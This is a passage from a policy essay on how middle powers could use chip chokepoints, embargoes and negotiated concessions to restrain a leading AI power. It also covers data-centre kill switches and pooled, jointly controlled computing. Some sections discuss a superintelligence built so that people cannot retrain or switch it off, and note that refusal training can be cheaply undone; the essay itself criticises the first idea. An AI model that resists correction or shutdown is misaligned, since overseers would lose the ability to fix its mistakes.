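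Better algorithms would weaken an embargo, just as they would weaken MIRI's limits on training. MIRI's plan allows for a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year, the lowest of the estimates Barnett cites, which go up to sixtyfold. Even at the threefold rate, a leader that got no new chips for two years could then train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing power at the start. This may overstate its progress, because researchers need computing power to find and test new algorithms. But it suggests that an embargo would slow the leader without stopping it.

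Barnett stresses that no point of no return is visible. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. He therefore advises governments to act early and cheaply by tracking chips, perhaps with location devices that work only if nobody tampers with them, and by developing ways to check what a data centre is running. He also advises them to keep the chip supply chain concentrated, which he considers easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. He does not expect anyone to find a way to make chips without giant factories in the near future.

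Barnett's advice is sound for a government that wants to keep its options open, but it does not entirely suit middle powers. He thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably also be willing to enforce restraint on others. Most middle powers have no frontier AI to restrain, so they could not show their resolve this way. Barnett also expects agreement to become harder if more countries develop advanced AI or stop following Washington or Beijing. The independence that would protect middle powers from a hegemon could therefore make a worldwide halt harder to arrange.

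If the United States wants restraint, chip production in Arizona is easy for it to monitor and does no harm to Barnett's plan. But the same factories take away some of the power other states would have to restrain the United States.

### What leverage is worth in four futures

The best time to act also depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues combine two variables: the speed of frontier progress and the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. They name the four resulting futures, such as Chokepoint World, where progress is fast and the premium is large. The table shows all four, and its last column gives a judgement about chip leverage in each.

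| Speed | Premium | Future | What chip leverage is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | A great deal, but perhaps only briefly |
| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | Steady value in bargaining for better access |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | Less for access, though everyone still needs chips |
| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | Useful mainly in ordinary trade disputes |

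In Chokepoint World, huge amounts of computing power produce dramatic gains, and companies learn to stop competitors from using their best models' answers to train cheaper ones. The United States keeps its lead in chips and pulls away from China. It then has the means and the motive to restrict access to its strongest models, especially those with military uses. Winter-Levy and colleagues think chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the futures that most threaten middle powers.

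Holding a chokepoint is valuable, but threatening to use it may not work in Chokepoint World, where the leader has the most to gain from defying a threat and the best AI for finding substitutes. A supplier would do better to obtain a lasting agreement before that world arrives than to threaten an embargo afterward. In Tiered Access, the supplier could wait, because slow progress would give the leader less help in replacing it.

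If progress were fast but cheap models stayed close behind the best ones, no single state would have much of a lead to contain. The greater dangers for middle powers would be failing to adapt and the misuse of models that anyone can download. Withholding chips from the United States would do little to reduce either danger.

The two variables are linked, and the world could move from one future to another. If progress came mainly from more computing power, it would tend to be fast and to widen the leader's advantage. Governments also have to choose before they know which future they are in. Taiwan has its chokepoint today because it invested in chips in the early 1980s.

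### How large the lead is now

The lag of open-weight models gives a rough measure of the frontier premium. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the first day on which a public closed model had matched each major open model's score. On 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

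Open models are further behind in hacking, which matters more for military power. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares China's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. Stewart puts its score at 160, against 171 for the best closed models in October, and warns that some scores come from only a few tests. In July, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held, with Kimi matching a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

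These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. If a company used its best model internally for four months before releasing it, a three-month public lag would actually be seven months.

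Today's lead is therefore probably between three months and a year, which is probably too short for the leader to disarm a nuclear power. But the danger of a lead depends on the speed of progress as well as its length in months. If automated research made progress ten times faster, three months would bring two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, middle powers would have to fall back on a model like Ergo, and the overall lag would nearly double even if the frontier did not advance. Washington might also restrict American open models, so a government that feels safe because good models are free is relying on decisions made in Beijing and Washington.

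An embargo would be hard to justify now because the lead is still short, but middle powers could use the time to prepare one. In the example at the start, the government saw a 5 percent chance of domination. Suppose new evidence will either raise this to 30 percent or reduce it to zero. For today's estimate to be 5 percent, the chance of the rise must be one in six. If the risk did rise and the government still had its present leverage, an embargo would bring an expected benefit of 6 at a cost of 2, a net gain of 4. Keeping the option open is therefore worth one-sixth of that gain today, or about 0.67, which is a third of the cost of an embargo.

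Several preparations would cost much less than that. Chip suppliers could agree to share information about orders, the Dutch parliament could pass a law allowing ASML's servicing to stop in an emergency, and governments could hire more people who can test models. American officials would see some of this, and the Dutch law would strengthen the case for an American alternative to ASML. The law would still be worth having if that alternative took ten years to build, but much less so if AI cut the time to two.

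## What the leading power could offer in return

A Dutch law that allowed ASML's servicing to stop in an emergency would also need clear rules for resuming it. Without them, Washington might expect the embargo to continue even if it gave in, and would then have no reason to give in.

### Why a threat needs assurance

In an earlier example, Washington put the chance of an embargo at 50 percent and the damage at 20, so it would give up a project worth less than 10. That assumed that complying would remove all the danger. Suppose Washington instead puts the chance of an embargo at 30 percent even if it complies. Complying then reduces the expected damage only from 10 to 6, so Washington will give up only a project worth less than 4. If it puts the chance at 50 percent either way, the threat has no effect, however damaging the embargo would be. In the notation used earlier, the leader complies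 only if (q − r) × L > G, where r is the chance that it suffers the loss despite complying.

Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for sanctions relief, and inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to them. The United States restored its sanctions in 2018 anyway, and the next year Iran began to exceed the limits.

Middle powers might sincerely intend to lift an embargo and still find it hard to do. A leader that stops a training run keeps its chips, researchers and models, so it could start again in secret. Governments that feared this would want to keep up the pressure. A lasting concession from the leader would make it safer for them to lift the embargo, and so make their promise to lift it easier to believe.

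The leader can also lose much less by making a concession than by stopping its project. If Washington values the project at 100 but would lose only 5 by guaranteeing its allies' independence, a threat with an expected loss of 10 is enough to win the guarantee, though far too little to end the project. This creates a commitment problem, because the guarantee has to hold after the leader has become much stronger.

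| Concession | What middle powers would get | How they could check it | How a stronger leader could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to frontier models | The best models on sale | Easily, for models already released | Cut off access |
| Limits on capability | Slower progress and perhaps a shorter lead | Audits inside AI companies | Resume training |
| Rules of restraint | Some protection from attack | By reading laws, but not secret programmes | Repeal the laws and retrain the models |
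| Allied kill switches | A way to punish a broken promise | Inspections of every large data centre | Disable the switches or build sites without them |
| AI that refuses to attack | Lasting protection, if it worked | Possibly not at all | Retrain or replace the AI, if people still could |
| Pooled computing power | A share in controlling AI | Tracking chips and inspecting sites | Seize the sites and disable the switches |

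### Guaranteed access to frontier models

Access to American AI models is the concession Washington has come closest to offering. In June, G7 leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Allied governments would know at once if they lost a model they were using, but would find it much harder to tell whether the United States was keeping a better one for itself.

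The US government has also changed its policy on access to AI models several times this year. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how it decided which allies could use the models best suited to cyber operations. Later in July, it was also choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that by October the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and then reversed the decision. If Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners, can lose its access this easily, a general promise gives allies little assurance.

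Under Davidson's plan for Forethought, countries would host secure data centres only in return for guaranteed access to AI models. He thinks American AI companies would welcome this because it would strengthen them against their own government. The host country might also insist on keeping an encrypted copy of each model that it could still run if its access were cut off.

Such a copy would soon be out of date, because open-weight models, at their current lag, would catch up with it about three months after a cut-off. A guarantee of future models would be worth far more, but those are the models a leader close to dominance would most want to keep to itself.

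### Limits on capability

The leader could instead agree to limit how capable its AI becomes. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

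Their suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

A limit on perplexity, unlike the limits on computing power in MIRI's draft agreement, would also cover gains from better algorithms, which usually lower a model's perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR, which evaluates AI models, making this point, though METR doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

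Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Companies measure loss before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss is also easy to game, and a limit based on it would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning.

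Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* suggests how large this gap might be. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general ability still rose about half as fast (plausibly 35 to 75 percent as fast) as those of the best open models. If the same held for closed models, a two-year cap on perplexity would still allow about a year's worth of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the pattern would hold, especially if a cap left companies with no other way to improve.

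A common limit could shorten the leader's lead, because other companies could catch up while it waited. That would help a middle power that fears a single hegemon, provided the limit also applied to Chinese companies. But foreign inspectors would need to test each model before its reinforcement learning and confirm that the company had not trained it on the test material.

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or the penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A company that loses ground to its rivals by pausing is unlikely to do it often unless they pause too. Even if every company agreed, their promises would not bind the US government,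 which could order one of them to carry on.

Britain wants governments to make the promises. On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, the compact could supply some of the checks missing from OpenAI's proposal. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that Britain needs the United States and China to join, and either could later leave.

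### Promises of restraint

Washington could also keep its lead and promise not to use it to destroy other states. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how Washington might make such a promise believable. The paper is mainly about reassuring adversaries that might otherwise attack, but allies would have similar doubts.

The leading power may have too little to lose by breaking its promise. If dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government, a loss of reputation worth 10 will not hold it back. A sacrifice made in advance does not help much either, because an aggressive government would gladly make it to avoid an attack, then exploit its lead later. The government's aims may also change, because voters may replace it or its leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

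Promises are more useful when other governments are unsure how dangerous the leader is. In the previous section's example, an embargo was worth imposing if the chance of domination was above 10 percent. Suppose a government sees a 30 percent chance that Washington will gain a decisive lead, and a 50 percent chance that Washington would then abuse that lead. The combined risk is 15 percent, which justifies an embargo. If new safeguards cut the chance of abuse to 30 percent, the combined risk would fall to 9 percent and the embargo would no longer be worthwhile, so even imperfect safeguards can prevent a confrontation.

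The US government could begin by offering assurances about how the AI itself will behave. AI companies publish model specifications, which describe how they intend their models to behave. These specifications could include respect for other countries' sovereignty, and companies could train their models to follow them. Other governments could read the specifications, but they could not tell whether a military version of a model followed the same rules. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests.

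Training may fail even when a company is sincere. In November, the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute warned that nobody knows how to ensure a model always behaves as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

Hardware limits would be built into the chips that run AI systems and would restrict what those systems can do. They would be harder to remove than instructions, but may take several years to develop. A model with no obvious military abilities could still contribute to general research that leads to new weapons.

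Institutional checks could start sooner. The Pentagon runs its most secret weapons projects as Special Access Programs, and it can disclose some of them to only a few senior members and staff of the congressional defence and intelligence committees. It could end this restriction for weapons developed with AI. Congress could also strengthen its control over first strikes and over covert action, which the president can sometimes reveal to only eight congressional leaders.

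The new rules would need careful wording. An earlier war powers bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An AI-run attack could fall outside that definition because it could be over in hours and involve no soldiers. A later Congress could also repeal the rules, and announcing them might convince other countries that such weapons were close.

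These promises would also leave allies exposed to coercion. *Demonstrating Restraint* addresses threats to a country's survival, and Washington could keep a promise not to threaten the Netherlands' survival while still dictating Dutch export policy. Middle powers would need a broader promise that covered coercion too.

Under the paper's more speculative ideas, the leading power would lose more by breaking its commitments. In one, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. If middle powers hosted half of America's computing power, an attack would put that half at risk. But a leading power might value dominance more than the chips, or it might capture them at the start of the attack, so the host would have to destroy them quickly.

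The United States could also build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. These would have to make up most of its arsenal, and the sensors that unlock them would have to be impossible to fool. A missile that disables itself outside a permitted area would be simpler to agree on, because it only has to detect its own location. The United States could also set some of its military data centres to lock automatically if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a loose precedent, since UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

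### Kill switches and a superintelligence that refuses

Davidson proposes two ways to bind the leader more tightly. The first is meant to protect the chips-for-access bargain by giving allies kill switches for American data centres, so that they could destroy the centres if the United States withdrew access. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project and does not expect anyone to adopt it until governments understand what superintelligence would mean for them. A related idea is to put American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space.

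Kill switches would give allies a threat they could carry out without missiles or hackers. They would still have to believe that the switches worked, and a full test would destroy what it was testing. They would also need to inspect every large data centre, because Washington could build new ones without switches. If Washington's AI became much better at hacking than the allies' AI, it might disable the switches without anyone noticing.

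Each ally with a switch would also be a danger to the United States. Suppose five allies each had a 1 percent chance per year of triggering its switch by mistake or losing control of it to hackers. The chance of at least one such failure would be about 5 percent a year and 40 percent over ten years. If two allies had to act together, and their failures were independent, the risk would fall to about 1 percent over ten years. But Washington could then escape punishment by winning over four of the allies instead of all five.

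Davidson's second proposal is a superintelligence built to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. It would help the United States grow richer than everyone else, but it could also guarantee other countries equal access to frontier AI. He argues that Washington might accept this because conquering its allies is not an important American goal, and in return they would cooperate economically and leave American data centres alone.

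Davidson himself objects that a refusal binds the United States only if Americans can't overcome it by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, changing the law or sending the army to destroy its data centres. A binding version would therefore hand military and political power to the AI permanently. To check that it was binding, other governments would have to establish that no combination of people and other AI systems could defeat the AI, which Davidson compares to predicting the winner of a civil war.

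*Demonstrating Restraint* raises a related difficulty. Each AI system would have to refuse to help build a successor without the same restriction. Many researchers think people need to be able to change an AI's goals to correct mistakes, but the leader could use that ability to remove the restriction. Without that ability, people may be unable to correct an AI that has misunderstood the restriction. A binding restriction could therefore lead to the loss of control that a middle power may fear most.

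Davidson thinks the realistic path is to hand over control gradually, with no clear point after which people could no longer take it back. He advises middle powers to start pressing now, while they still have leverage, for openness about the specifications of AI used in the US government and for military AI that obeys international law. Those demands are reasonable even if the superintelligence he describes is never safe to build, because meeting them would make abuse harder to commit and easier to detect without giving an AI the final say.

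### Pooled computing power and shared off-switches

Other plans would place AI under joint control. The multi-sovereign proposal, which would also have Europe announce thresholds backed by French nuclear forces, calls for an international organisation to concentrate most frontier computing power at a few monitored sites. The organisation would develop AI there, track chips from the factory onwards, and let members use its models for approved purposes. It could punish violations by cutting off access to its best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power, with harsher penalties requiring more votes.

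Member states would also hold their own remote off-switches. About 30 percent of members could trigger them together, though the proposal allows for a higher threshold. In extreme cases, a single state could attack a site, which is why the sites would be far from cities. A minority could also impose a pause in AI development against the organisation's wishes.

The low threshold makes it hard for a group of states to protect a dangerous project, but easier for a group to abuse the switches. The table assumes 30 members with one vote each.

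| Threshold | Votes needed to switch AI off | Members needed to block a switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 9 | 22 |
| 50 percent | 15 | 16 |
| 60 percent | 18 | 13 |

If 30 percent of the vote were enough to order a shutdown, a superpower could shut down computing that everyone relied on by winning over eight small states. Requiring 60 percent would make this much harder, but the superpower could then block a shutdown of its own project with twelve partners. Weighting votes by population or wealth would give small states less influence, but it might give the United States or China enough votes to act alone. A better rule might let a minority order a short pause and require a majority to extend it.

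The organisation might also become dangerous itself, because whoever controlled it would control most of the world's best AI. The proposal would restrict how it used that AI and let members remove its leaders. The off-switches are a further defence, but they have to keep working against an organisation or host country that has better AI than the states holding the switches. Many of the first sites would probably be in the United States, which could seize them.

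Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* outlines a version more attractive to the United States, which would hold 52 percent of the votes and host half of the data centres. It could make most decisions alone, but major ones would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and its leader would have access to kill switches.

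In return, the United States would get a chance to entrench its dominance in AI. The multi-sovereign proposal would instead require it to put most of its computing power under an organisation it did not control. Middle powers would have less influence in Forethought's version, but the United States is more likely to accept it. Much would depend on whether the middle powers' kill switches still worked after a decade of American-led development.

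### Restraint and resilience without threats

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes Resilient Equilibrium, an alternative to threats of attack. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and might cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would watch foreign AI closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. It would also disperse, conceal and defend its AI sites. Mazarr argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because both sides could retaliate after an attack, and that MAIM wrongly replaces this with a constant readiness to strike first.

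Mazarr's plan relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. Biology or strategy, for example, might lag behind coding. No country would then gain complete dominance all at once, and the main danger would be a growing series of separate threats, such as cyberattacks on power grids. If automated research produced a sudden leap instead, the promises he proposes would be weak protection, and he admits that promises alone could not overcome the distrust between Washington and Beijing.

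Middle powers could not follow the whole plan because they lack the frontier AI needed to keep up. The plan would also reduce their leverage, since dispersed and defended American data centres would be harder to sabotage and might not have allied kill switches. A promise between the superpowers not to attack each other would not stop either from dominating everyone else.

Middle powers could still adopt the resilience measures without anyone's permission. Better cyber defences, spare computing power and hospitals that can run without American models would all reduce the harm from another cut-off, and Washington could not withdraw them as it can a promise. These measures would help much less against a leader whose AI could break into any network or disable a country's armed forces.
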